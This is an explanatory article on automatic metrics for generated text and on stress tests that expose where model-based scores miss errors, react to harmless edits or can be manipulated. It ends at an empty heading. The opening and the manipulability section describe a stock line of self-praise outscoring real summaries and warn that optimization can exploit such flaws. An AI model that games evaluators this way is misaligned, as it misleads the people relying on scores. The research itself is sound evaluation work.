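# Stress-testing automatic metrics for generated text: how model-based scores miss errors, react to irrelevant changes and can be manipulated

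## The main kinds of automatic text metric and how they compute a score

An automatic text metric scores generated text, such as a translation, a summary or a chatbot's answer, without a person having to read it. Developers use metrics to compare systems and, increasingly, to train them, because human ratings are slow and expensive. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced a set of news summaries with one stock line of praise, "this is a really coherent and consistent summary". The metric UniEval scored the stock line 0.905 out of 1 and the real summaries 0.864.

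How a metric fails depends largely on what it computes. Most metrics compare the scored text with a *reference*, a trusted answer, usually written by a person. A *reference-free* metric uses the source document or the question instead. The *generator* is the model that wrote the scored text.

### Word overlap

The oldest metrics still in use count shared words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed the best-known one, *BLEU*, for machine translation in 2002. BLEU cuts a translation into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and computes the fraction that also occur in a reference. With a plain fraction, a translation consisting of the word "the" seven times would score 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore credits a word at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference, which lowers the score to 2/7.

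The calculation runs for n from 1 to 4 over a whole test set, and BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a penalty for brevity:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here c is the total length of the translations, and r is the total length of the references closest to them in length. Without the penalty, the two-word output "of the" would score very well against any reference containing that phrase. Against a 16-word reference, the penalty multiplies its score by $e^{-7}$, which is less than a thousandth.

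Lin's *ROUGE* introduced a set of metrics for scoring summaries. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that also appear in the summary, so it measures recall (how much of the reference the summary covers), whereas BLEU measures precision (how much of the translation the references support). ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. ROUGE-2 can give the same score to sentences with different meanings. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only one two-word sequence with it, "the gunman". ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5.

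Synonyms defeat both metrics. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars".

### Embedding similarity

That last example comes from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), which replaced exact matches with graded ones. A pretrained language model such as BERT converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. Tokens with related meanings tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar their directions are, and it is 1 when they point the same way.

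BERTScore takes a reference with m tokens, whose embeddings are $u_1,\dots,u_m$, and a scored text with n tokens, whose embeddings are $v_1,\dots,v_n$. For each reference token it finds the most similar token in the scored text, and the average of those best cosines is recall. The same search in the other direction gives precision, and F is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,\cos(u_i,v_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,\cos(u_i,v_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

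Take the reference "snow closed schools" and the scored text "snow shut colleges", with invented but plausible cosines:

| Reference token | snow | shut | colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| closed | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| schools | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The best values in the three rows are 0.96, 0.88 and 0.80, so recall is their average, 2.64/3 = 0.88. The best values in the columns are the same, so precision and F are also 0.88. BLEU would count one matching word out of three.

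Deleting "colleges", with the other cosines held fixed for simplicity, raises precision to (0.96 + 0.88)/2 = 0.92 because it removes the weakest match. Recall falls to (0.96 + 0.88 + 0.50)/3 = 0.78 because the closest remaining match for "schools" is "shut". F is 0.84. A user who looks only at precision would conclude that the text had improved.

Two refinements are common. One weights each token by its rarity, because a match on "schools" is more informative than a match on "the". The other rescales the raw scores, which fall in a narrow range. Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, mention researchers who distrusted BERTScore because a nonsensical output got 0.74, and reply that 0.74 may be an ordinary score for bad text. To rescale, Zhang and colleagues score a million pairs of randomly matched sentences,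 take the average score b, and report $(R-b)/(1-b)$ instead of R, and likewise for P and F. If b were 0.70, a raw 0.74 would become 0.13. Rescaling makes scores easier to interpret without changing their ranking.

### Comparing whole collections

A request to continue a story has no single correct answer, so a reference text is of little use. For such open-ended writing, *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares a set of machine-written texts with a set of human-written ones, rather than scoring each text individually.

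The procedure first turns each text into one embedding, by default with the language model GPT-2. This embedding is the model's representation of the text's final token, as He and colleagues point out. A clustering algorithm then sorts the human and machine embeddings together into groups, usually 500 groups for 5,000 texts. Counting the texts of each kind in each group gives two histograms, P for human-written texts and Q for machine-written texts.

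Two things can be wrong with Q. It may put weight where people write nothing, as when a model repeats itself endlessly, or it may leave empty regions where people do write. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, captures the first problem as KL(Q|P) and the second as KL(P|Q). Either quantity becomes infinite if one histogram has a zero where the other does not. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each histogram with a blend of both, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, and plotting the points

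$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P|R_\lambda)}\right)$$

as λ runs from 0 to 1, with c a scaling constant. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only when the two distributions coincide.

### Average log-probability

A language model assigns a probability to each next token given the tokens before it, and several metrics use those probabilities directly. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. If the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives the actual tokens is one in twenty, perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity is better, and computing it takes only the text and a model, without a reference or source.

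BARTScore adds a second text. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, start from BART, a model that reads one text and generates another, and ask how probable BART finds text y after reading text x. With equal weight on every token, in the notation of *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) with the letters adjusted, the score is

$$\text{BARTScore}(x\to y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

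where m is the number of tokens in y. What the score measures depends on which text goes where:

| Variant | x (input) | y (output whose probability counts) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | source document | scored text |
| Precision | reference | scored text |
| Recall | scored text | reference |
| F | | arithmetic mean of precision and recall |

The faithfulness variant is reference-free. All the variants return negative numbers with no natural scale. One poor summary of a football article scored −5.45 for precision and −4.93 for recall, giving an F of −5.19. A precision of −5.45 means that BART gave the summary's tokens a typical probability of about 0.4%. That figure is hard to interpret without comparing it with another summary of the same article.

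### Regression on human ratings

None of the metrics described so far is trained on human ratings of quality. In translation, years of shared evaluation campaigns at the WMT conference have produced enough of these ratings to train a model to predict them. They come in several forms, including direct assessment, in which raters, mostly non-experts, score a translation from 0 to 100, and MQM, in which professional translators mark individual errors. In MQM, a minor error usually adds 1 point and a major one 5, so a lower total is better.

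Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, feed the source, the translation and the reference through a multilingual encoder, which yields one embedding for each: s, h and r. COMET then combines them into

$$[\,h;\; r;\; h\odot s;\; h\odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

where ⊙ multiplies two embeddings element by element. A small neural network maps this vector to a score, and training minimises the squared difference between that score and the human rating. An alternative version learns from pairs that people have ranked and moves the better translation closer to the source and the reference. To get a reference-free COMET, developers leave the reference out of the input, as *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains. *BLEURT* (2020) describes a relative that starts from BERT, warms it up on a large number of synthetic sentence pairs and only then fits it to human ratings.

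*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes MetricX-25, a recent Google metric in this family. It is built on the 12-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 3, and the same trained model accepts input with or without a reference. The training data include a small proportion of deliberately bad translations that omit content, add content, or are fluent but unrelated to the source. Juraska and colleagues added these because ordinary WMT data contain too few such cases for the model to learn to recognise them.

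### Yes/no questions

UniEval, the metric that preferred the stock line, poses questions. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, give the language model T5 the summary, the document or reference where relevant, and a question such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score is the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two permitted answers:

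$$s=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

UniEval measures different qualities depending on the question it is given. Zhong and colleagues trained it without human scores, using good summaries as examples of "Yes" and damaging them by rule to make examples of "No". To make a summary incoherent, they replaced a sentence with one from another summary. To make it inconsistent, they changed names or numbers, or replaced words with their opposites.

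For the football summary above, the results were close to the experts' opinions:

| Quality | Experts | UniEval |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Fluency | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Relevance | 0.33 | 0.28 |

ROUGE-1 gave the same summary 0.44 and BERTScore gave it 0.24. Each is a single number, so it cannot distinguish fluent sentences from a coherent whole. UniEval's developers chose this example, but it shows why people wanted separate scores for separate qualities.

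### Prompted judges

A *judge* is a general-purpose language model that is given its task in ordinary language, for example to rate an answer to a question, and needs no special training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic formats. In single-answer grading, the judge receives one answer and returns a number. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers and returns a winner or a tie. Pairwise comparison can reveal small differences that separate grades obscure, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so 20 systems make 190 pairs.

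Either format can include a reference, which can make grading much more accurate on questions with a right answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, with the answers to each shown in two orders. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 6, and providing a reference solution reduced it to 3. Ten questions is a tiny sample, and GPT-4 is an old model. In one elementary problem, GPT-4 could find the solution when given only the question, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it.

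A newer format uses a *rubric*, a set of written criteria that a judge applies. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the score is the share of criteria the answer meets, often weighted. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes two contrasting benchmarks. A criterion in IFEval can be as simple as "no commas", which a program can check. HealthBench, for medical chat, has 5,000 test cases and 48,562 different criteria, many of them matters of opinion, such as tone. Some of its criteria are negative, so an answer that meets them loses points.

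### What people use in 2026

Pombal and colleagues call judges the de facto approach for evaluating open-ended output. They report that rubrics are increasingly popular for benchmarks and for reinforcement learning, a form of training that pushes a model towards outputs with higher scores. When a metric is used for training, its mistakes carry over into the trained model.

Translation researchers still use specialised metrics. Juraska and colleagues consider trained neural models the most successful, both those that predict a score and those that mark the erroneous words. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes COMET as a significant advance over surface matching.

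People still use the older formulas when they have reference texts and want a repeatable score that takes little compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches ROUGE and BERTScore. *COMPASS* (2026) uses BERTScore for an agent framework, and *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it for descriptions of traffic scenes. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025) uses both BERTScore and BARTScore to evaluate a chip-design assistant. Individual papers like these show that a metric is in use, but not how common it is.

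### How researchers validate a metric

The usual test of a metric is whether its scores agree with people's. Researchers collect outputs from many systems, have people rate them, and compute a correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relation is to a straight line, while Spearman's compares rank orders. Kendall's τ counts pairs. In the version that Rei and colleagues used,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{concordant}-\text{discordant}}{\text{concordant}+\text{discordant}}$$

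where a pair of translations is concordant if the metric scores the one that people preferred higher, and discordant otherwise. For English to Czech, the ranking version of COMET reached 0.603 and BLEU 0.364. In plainer terms, COMET ordered about 80% of the pairs as people did, and BLEU about 68%.

A metric's correlation with human judgments depends heavily on whether it is calculated over individual texts or whole systems. Averaging over thousands of sentences removes noise, so system-level correlations can look almost perfect. Zhang and colleagues report system-level correlations of at least 0.988 for BERTScore's F on translation into English from six languages, but only 0.499 from Turkish. The Turkish test included only five systems, so a single misplaced system can greatly lower or raise the correlation.

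Judges are commonly evaluated by how often they pick the answer that people picked. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) lists eight benchmarks made of questions with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. The preference may come from people or from GPT-4, and if it comes from GPT-4, the benchmark measures agreement with another language model.

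A high correlation is good evidence about the sort of text that is common in the validation data, but weak evidence about anything rare there. Suppose people have ranked 1,000 pairs of translations, and in 10 of them one translation is ranked lower because its ending is missing. A metric that orders 90% of the other 990 pairs correctly but gets all 10 of these wrong has 891 concordant pairs and 109 discordant ones, so τ is 0.782. If it got all 10 right, τ would be 0.802. A difference of 0.02 is too small to reveal that the metric fails on every missing ending. A kind of text that is absent from the data, such as a stock line of self-praise, cannot affect the correlation.

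This is why it is useful to run stress tests, in which a researcher changes a text in a known way and checks the score. They don't replace correlation studies, because a crude metric can pass them, and a metric can fail some of them badly even if it is accurate on average. BLEU, for example, passed all of He and colleagues' translation tests, but metrics based on language models agree better with human judgments.

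### Insensitivity, brittleness and manipulability

A stress test starts from a *gold text*, which researchers have good reason to think is high quality. They then make a controlled change, called a *perturbation*, to the text, the prompt or the scoring instructions. Whether the metric's response counts as a failure depends on how the change affects the text's quality.

A *directional test* uses a perturbation that makes the text worse, so the score should fall. A metric that fails this test shows *insensitivity*. For example, ROUGE-2 is insensitive to the difference between "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police".

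If a perturbation doesn't change the quality of a text, the score shouldn't change either. Checking this is called an *invariance test*, and failing it is called *brittleness*. Papineni and colleagues gave an example: BLEU heavily penalises the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" if every reference uses "economy of East Asia". They expected such accidents to cancel out over a large test set with references from several translators. That is a reasonable argument for using BLEU to compare systems, but it doesn't justify relying on the score for a single sentence.

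*Manipulability* is the degree to which text can raise a score without doing the task better. UniEval's stock line is an example. Because the line is also much worse than the summaries it replaced, the metric fails a directional test too. The practical danger of manipulability, beyond the accidental damage that an insensitive metric misses, is that text nobody would write in good faith can score well. Such text is no longer rare once leaderboard contestants or training processes optimize for the score.

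## How a stress test is built and scored

To test whether a translation metric detects missing endings, a researcher cuts the end off a good translation, checks that the shortened copy is worse, and runs the metric on both versions to see whether the score falls. Most stress tests follow these steps, but they differ in where the undamaged text comes from, how severely they damage it and what counts as a failure.

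### Scoring one human translation against another

The gold text can't serve as its own reference. A similarity metric such as BERTScore gives an exact copy a perfect score, so almost any change would lower the score, and every metric would look sensitive. He and colleagues avoided this by using data with two human translations of each source text. They treated translation A as the gold text and scored it against translation B. They assumed that people make fewer translation errors than machines, so a metric should give A a high score.

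They did this for 1,000 German–English items from the 2021 WMT campaign. They then damaged A, left the source and B untouched, and ran the metric again. The metric passes only if the damaged set gets a lower average score than the gold set. Because the rule applies to averages, a metric can pass even if it scores some damaged sentences higher than the originals.

For news summaries, He and colleagues used the dataset's original reference summaries as gold texts and ten other human-written summaries of each article as references. For open-ended writing, they split 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs in half and used one half as gold texts and the other as the collection of human writing that MAUVE requires. Most WMT items are a single sentence and can't be used in tests that reorder sentences, so they also assembled 100 passages from TED talks, averaging seven sentences each.

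### Measuring the amount of noise

He and colleagues wrote ten fluency tests, which mostly damage grammar, and eight consistency tests, which damage order, logic or facts. In most of them the researcher can set how much noise to add. To put the amounts on one scale, He and colleagues defined a noise ratio:

$$\text{noise ratio}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\frac{\text{Lev}(h',h)}{\text{len}(h)}$$

H is the set of gold texts, h′ is the noised version of a text h in H, and Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The table uses an invented gold text of 15 words: "She flew to the summit in Oslo. Her deputy stayed behind for talks in Madrid." Edits are counted in words, ignoring punctuation.

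| Perturbation | Noised text | Edits | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the article | She flew to summit in Oslo. Her deputy stayed behind for talks in Madrid. | 1 | 1/15 ≈ 0.07 |
| Cut the last three words | She flew to the summit in Oslo. Her deputy stayed behind for | 3 | 3/15 = 0.20 |
| Switch the place names | She flew to the summit in Madrid. Her deputy stayed behind for talks in Oslo. | 2 | 2/15, halved ≈ 0.07 |

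The last ratio is halved because Levenshtein distance has no swap operation and counts each swap as two substitutions. Swapping the names makes both sentences false, but it gives the same ratio as leaving out "the". He et al. call the ratio a crude proxy, and its safest use is to compare different amounts of the same noise.

Their stricter rule requires the score to fall at every step as noise increases. They spaced the noise levels about five percentage points apart or more and repeated each level with five random seeds. Suppose a metric gives the gold set 0.80 and gives sets with noise ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 scores of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.70. Every noised set scores below the gold set, but the metric fails because its score rose when the noise doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. The rule also fails a metric that lowers the score for any damage, regardless of how much there is.

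### From software testing to metric testing

The method comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where a programmer who doesn't know a program's correct output can check how the output changes when the input changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language models with a toolkit called CheckList. Its three kinds of test are simple examples with known answers, invariance tests, and directional tests. The last two work on unlabelled text.

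Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, tested models that rate the sentiment of tweets to airlines. Changing the name of a city shouldn't affect the rating. Adding "You are lame." shouldn't make it more positive, and they counted a failure only if the rating rose by more than 0.1. This rule is more lenient than He and colleagues' because a model that ignores the insult passes. CheckList also generates examples in bulk from templates. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces "I didn't love the food" and every other combination of the words listed for each slot.

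*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) adapted the approach to metrics. It used 34 templates for six tasks, including translation and image captioning, each aimed at one of 18 criteria such as fluency or coverage. A template for factual correctness turns "Cameron is the director of Titanic" into "Kate is the director of Titanic".

Knowing that a score should fall doesn't tell a researcher how far. Sai and colleagues therefore asked 15 annotators to rate, from 0 to 10, how much each template alters a text. They then compared the change in the human score with the change in the metric's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

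$$s=(h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}})-(f_{\text{after}}-f_{\text{before}})$$

Here h is the human score and f is the metric's score. If the annotators' average penalty is 6 out of 10, the human score falls from 1 to 0.4. If the metric's score falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, then s = −0.6 − (−0.1) = −0.5. A negative value means that the metric penalizes the change too little, a positive value means that it penalizes the change too much, and zero means that it matches the human judgment. The same formula applies to harmless changes, such as contracting "we are" to "we're", for which the change in the human score should be close to zero. The annotators rated templates rather than individual outputs, so every text that a template changes has the same expected drop in human score. A wrong name, for example, gets the same penalty whether it is central to the text or incidental.

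*OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for metrics that score stories, tests harmful and harmless changes separately. Its discrimination test, a form of directional test, labels coherent human-written stories 1 and damaged stories 0. Each damaged story has one of eight kinds of flaw, such as a repeated sentence or an "after" changed to "before". The metric's scores should correlate strongly with these labels. In the invariance test, the stories labelled 0 are altered only with synonyms, paraphrases, missing commas, contractions or a few typos, so the correlation should be near zero.

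Guan and colleagues used correlations because they considered CheckList's failure rates unsuitable for continuous scores, which can move slightly after almost any edit. They also explained that an invariance test isn't enough by itself, because a useless metric that gave every text the same score would pass it. They ran the discrimination test only on reference-free metrics, because a reference-based metric would have compared each human-written story with itself. The second human text used by He and colleagues removes that restriction.

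### Four places to intervene in a judge

With a formula such as BERTScore, a researcher can change little besides the texts. A judge also has instructions. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, describe a tool that can alter a judging task in four places:

- **The judge's prompt.** Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning should leave the verdict alone.
- **The rubric.** So should listing the same criteria in a different order.
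- **The input**, meaning the request that the generator answered. Adding a requirement to it while keeping the old answer should lower the score.
- **The output**, meaning the answer or answers that the judge evaluates. Damaging an answer should lower its score too.

The tool can also change input and output together, for example by renaming a person in both to look for social bias.

A judge may give different verdicts on the same item in two identical runs. Hassell and colleagues therefore first run it several times on unmodified items and take the most common verdict or the average score as the baseline. The *flip rate* is the share of items on which a verdict changes. If a judge's verdict changes on 5% of unchanged items and 6% of reformatted ones, formatting explains little of its instability.

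Whether a metric passes also depends on how much score change the test tolerates. In a demonstration with a scale from 1 to 10, Hassell and colleagues counted a one-point change as no change in invariance tests, where the edit is harmless, and counted any decrease as success in directional tests, where the edit is harmful. These settings make both kinds of test easier to pass, because a one-point drop is enough to pass either one.

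Metrics that score whole collections of texts need a different baseline, because rewriting every text can shift a score like MAUVE even if the writing is just as good. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) describes nine perturbations, including contradictions, reversed causes and topic drift, and compares the shift from each with the shift from harmless paraphrasing. A metric detects an error type only if the two shifts are distinguishable.

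### Labels without annotators

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests, without collecting any human preferences, judges that compare two answers. Each pair consists of a good answer and a damaged copy of it, so the right verdict is known in advance. KC calls this gold-labelling by degradation. The label is right only if the perturbation actually damaged the answer. A rule that corrupts numbers, for example, leaves an answer without numbers unchanged.

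BabelJudge perturbs answers in five ways, each at two severities. It drops sentences from the end, shuffles sentences, corrupts numbers, deletes names or pads the answer with repeated sentences. Padding makes the worse copy longer, which exposes a preference for length. BabelJudge presents every pair to the judge in both orders. Nine more perturbations damage records of software agents at work, for example by inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist or ending the record halfway.

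KC combines the results into a reliability score:

$$R=(0.6\,a+0.4\,k)\,(1-0.8\,|\Delta|)\,\bigl(1-0.7\max(0,\,2v-1)\bigr)$$

Here a is the share of verdicts, leaving out ties, that favour the undamaged answer, and k is the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. Δ is the difference in the undamaged answer's win rate between the two orders, and v is the share of padded copies that win. A judge that always picks the first answer has a = 0.5, k = 0, Δ = 1 and v = 0.5, so its R is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, while its score on accuracy alone would be 0.5. The weights are KC's own choice, and other weights could rank two judges differently, so the four components are more informative than R.

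Hassell and colleagues don't use directional tests for pairwise judging, because each pair contains two different answers and the better one can still win after being made slightly worse.

### Checking the perturbation

Many newer suites have a language model write the damaged text, but unlike a simple rule, the model may not do exactly what was specified. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) encountered this problem with FBI, a benchmark of 2,400 perturbed answers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the gold answers and then damaged them in 22 ways. Students compared each damaged answer with its gold answer and marked it valid, invalid or *score-invariant*, meaning that the change didn't deserve a penalty. FBI uses these failed attempts at damage, together with paraphrases, as its 516 invariance items.

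Doddapaneni and colleagues checked only a random quarter of the gold answers. They argue that the quality of the gold answers isn't critical, because the test only requires the damaged answer to score lower than the original. That is reasonable unless the judge gives the original the lowest possible score. Hassell and colleagues exclude such items from directional tests.

The *Judge Reliability Harness*, which Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built at the RAND Corporation, makes human review optional. One model rewrites answers to break the rubric, paraphrases them, or changes their layout or length, and a second model checks the result. For graded scales, the harness also generates an answer for each score level, and the judge being tested passes if its score matches the intended one. That intended score comes from other language models unless a person reviews it.

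A fixed list of perturbations also cannot suit every scorer. Adding relevant detail to a summary, for example, should lower its concision score but may raise its coverage score. In *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), an agent reads a scorer's specification and devises tests for that scorer. A test case is valid only if the planned change fits the scorer's purpose, the text reflects that change, and the expected relation holds for that particular text. If each condition holds 90% of the time given the ones before it, only 73% of cases are valid. A panel of language models decides whether each case meets these conditions.

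One of their cases adds a sentence that belittles a residents' association, without swearing, to a neutral description of an energy audit. To pass, the toxicity score must not fall by more than a small allowance for noise. As in CheckList, a scorer also passes if its score doesn't change at all.

Test suites differ even on typos. Sai et al. and Doddapaneni et al. treat spelling errors as damage, while Guan et al. treat a few of them as harmless. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the score should reflect a text's polish or only its content.

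### Damaging the reference

Metrics that use a reference can also go wrong when the reference contains errors. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) test this in *REBEAL* by keeping the scored translation fixed and damaging the reference in seven ways, including typos, swapped names, flipped negations and text in the wrong language. They apply some types of damage to 30, 60 or 90% of the reference. The violation rate is the share of items on which the translation scores higher with the damaged reference than with the clean one. A second measure gives the average size of the difference. To check the damage, native speakers compared samples of clean and damaged references. They preferred the clean one in 99.8% of cases and called the rest ties.

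The main suites define success differently, so their failure rates aren't directly comparable. When a score stays the same after the text is damaged, He and colleagues count that as a failure, but Kim and colleagues don't count it as a violation.

| Suite | Year | What it perturbs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation CheckLists (Sai and colleagues) | 2021 | Scored text | Metric's change is close to the human change |
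| OpenMEVA (Guan and colleagues) | 2021 | Stories | High correlation with labels for damage, near zero for harmless edits |
| Blind-spot tests (He and colleagues) | 2022 | Scored text | Average score falls as noise grows |
| FBI (Doddapaneni and colleagues) | 2024 | Answer | Damaged answer scores lower, loses to the gold answer, or misses full marks when the judge has a reference |
| Judge Reliability Harness (Dev and colleagues) | 2026 | Answer or agent transcript | Judge's score equals the expected score |
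| BabelJudge (KC) | 2026 | Answer or agent record | Judge picks the undamaged version in both orders |
| MAWILE (Hassell and colleagues) | 2026 | Prompt, rubric, input, output | Verdict stays within a tolerance or moves as expected |
| SANE (Ludwick and Hsiao) | 2026 | Text, with tests devised for each scorer | Scores keep the expected relation, within a noise allowance |
| REBEAL (Kim and colleagues) | 2026 | Reference | Score is no higher with the damaged reference |

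## Errors early in a text, reordered sentences and missing endings

MAUVE represents each text by the embedding of its last token. He et al. suspected that this embedding might contain little information about the beginning of the text. To test this, they took 1,000 Wikipedia passages of just under 256 tokens as gold texts and replaced ten consecutive tokens in each, about 4% of the passage, at the very start, in the middle or at the very end. The replacements were either random tokens from the model's vocabulary or the original ten tokens in shuffled order. A reader would notice the gibberish in any of these positions, so the score should fall sharply in all three cases.

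The embeddings came from GPT-2 (MAUVE's default), RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The top row gives the gold texts' scores, and the other rows give the changes from those scores.

| Damage | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Random tokens at the start | −1.3% | −96.1% | −97.4% |
| Random tokens in the middle | −6.5% | −89.7% | −96.6% |
| Random tokens at the end | −99.4% | −96.3% | −99.0% |
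| Shuffled tokens at the start | −4.7% | −64.7% | −95.5% |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | −1.8% | −37.8% | −83.1% |
| Shuffled tokens at the end | −97.9% | −75.0% | −95.7% |

With GPT-2, random tokens at the start of the text lowered the score from 0.961 to 0.949. That drop of 0.012 is smaller than the standard deviation of the damaged set's score over five runs, which was 0.016. A test that checked only whether the score fell would pass the metric, but a story generator that opened every story with a few words of gibberish could still get a nearly perfect score.

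GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only the last token's embedding can draw on the whole passage, though it may not do so in practice. He and colleagues looked at the model's attention weights, which show roughly how much each token contributes to the embedding of another. GPT-2's attention went mostly to the tokens just before the current one. RoBERTa, which is trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, attended heavily to particular tokens wherever they stood. Both models also gave a large share of attention to the very first token, but this evidently didn't help GPT-2 register damage there. The analysis covers only two randomly chosen passages, and attention is an indirect guide to what an embedding contains. Still, the scores are consistent with the explanation that GPT-2 misses early errors because its attention goes mostly to nearby tokens.

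MAUVE's near-total collapse when the last ten tokens are damaged probably exaggerates how well GPT-2 embeddings capture endings. All the gold passages stop at the end of a sentence, so nearly all finish with a full stop or a similar mark. The damage usually puts something else in that final position, which is where MAUVE takes its embedding. The clustering step can then sort the damaged passages into groups that contain hardly any human text, which drives the score towards zero.

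### Sentences in the wrong order

To test order on a larger scale, He and colleagues swapped random pairs of sentences in the same passages, which typically have seven or eight sentences. They left the last sentence in place because MAUVE reacts strongly to any change at the end. One passage recounts the wartime life of a Norwegian named Andersen: the German invasion, his letter to a Nazi newspaper and arrest, then his sabotage from a prison hospital. After six swaps, the passage goes straight from the weapons depot in his workshop to the hospital, and the invasion comes second to last. Each sentence is still good English, but a reader would struggle to follow the story.

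MAUVE failed this test with both GPT-2 and RoBERTa embeddings. Both versions' scores changed sharply when the researchers swapped smaller units, such as the stretches between punctuation marks. So MAUVE with RoBERTa could detect ten bad tokens anywhere in a passage but not a muddled sequence of events.

ELECTRA passed. Its training gives it a text in which another model has replaced some of the words, and it has to identify the replacements. He and colleagues suggest that this makes its embeddings sensitive to errors, which is plausible, although they didn't test it separately. They also checked the three versions against people's rankings of eight text generators:

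| MAUVE with | How human-like | How interesting | How sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.952 | 0.738 | 0.881 |
| RoBERTa | 0.929 | 0.786 | 0.881 |
| ELECTRA | 0.976 | 0.857 | 0.976 |

These are Spearman correlations over only eight generators, so a small change in ranking shifts them noticeably. A value of 0.976 means that the metric's ranking differs from people's by one swap of neighbours, and 0.952 means two such swaps. ELECTRA's lead over GPT-2 on human-likeness is therefore a single swap, but it was ahead on all three qualities. However, ELECTRA penalizes missing articles and prepositions much more heavily than other metrics do, so a generator that makes small grammatical slips could get an unfairly low score.

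Some other metrics also handled reordered sentences poorly. On news summaries, the recall variant of BARTScore failed the switching test, and ROUGE-2 scores fell only marginally because moving a sentence changes only the two-word sequences that cross its boundaries. However, summaries in this dataset usually have about three sentences, and a swap may do little harm if each sentence reports a separate fact. The Wikipedia result is stronger evidence because those passages depend more on sentence order.

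*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* covers the extreme case of a comparison that uses only word counts, which can't react to shuffled sentences because the counts don't change. The paper's own metric compares the internal states of Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model than GPT-2, after a prompt about coherence. This metric reacted more strongly as more sentences were moved. The model's next-word predictions were a weaker guide. They shifted towards "incoherent", but the continuation was often "incoherent or coherent", and most of the remaining shift went to phrases that just continued the prompt. A metric can therefore detect disorder from a model's internal states even when the same model's next-word predictions don't clearly indicate it.

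For people who want to keep using MAUVE with RoBERTa, He and colleagues recommend adding GPT-2 perplexity, which passed the switching test.

### How a missing ending can raise a score

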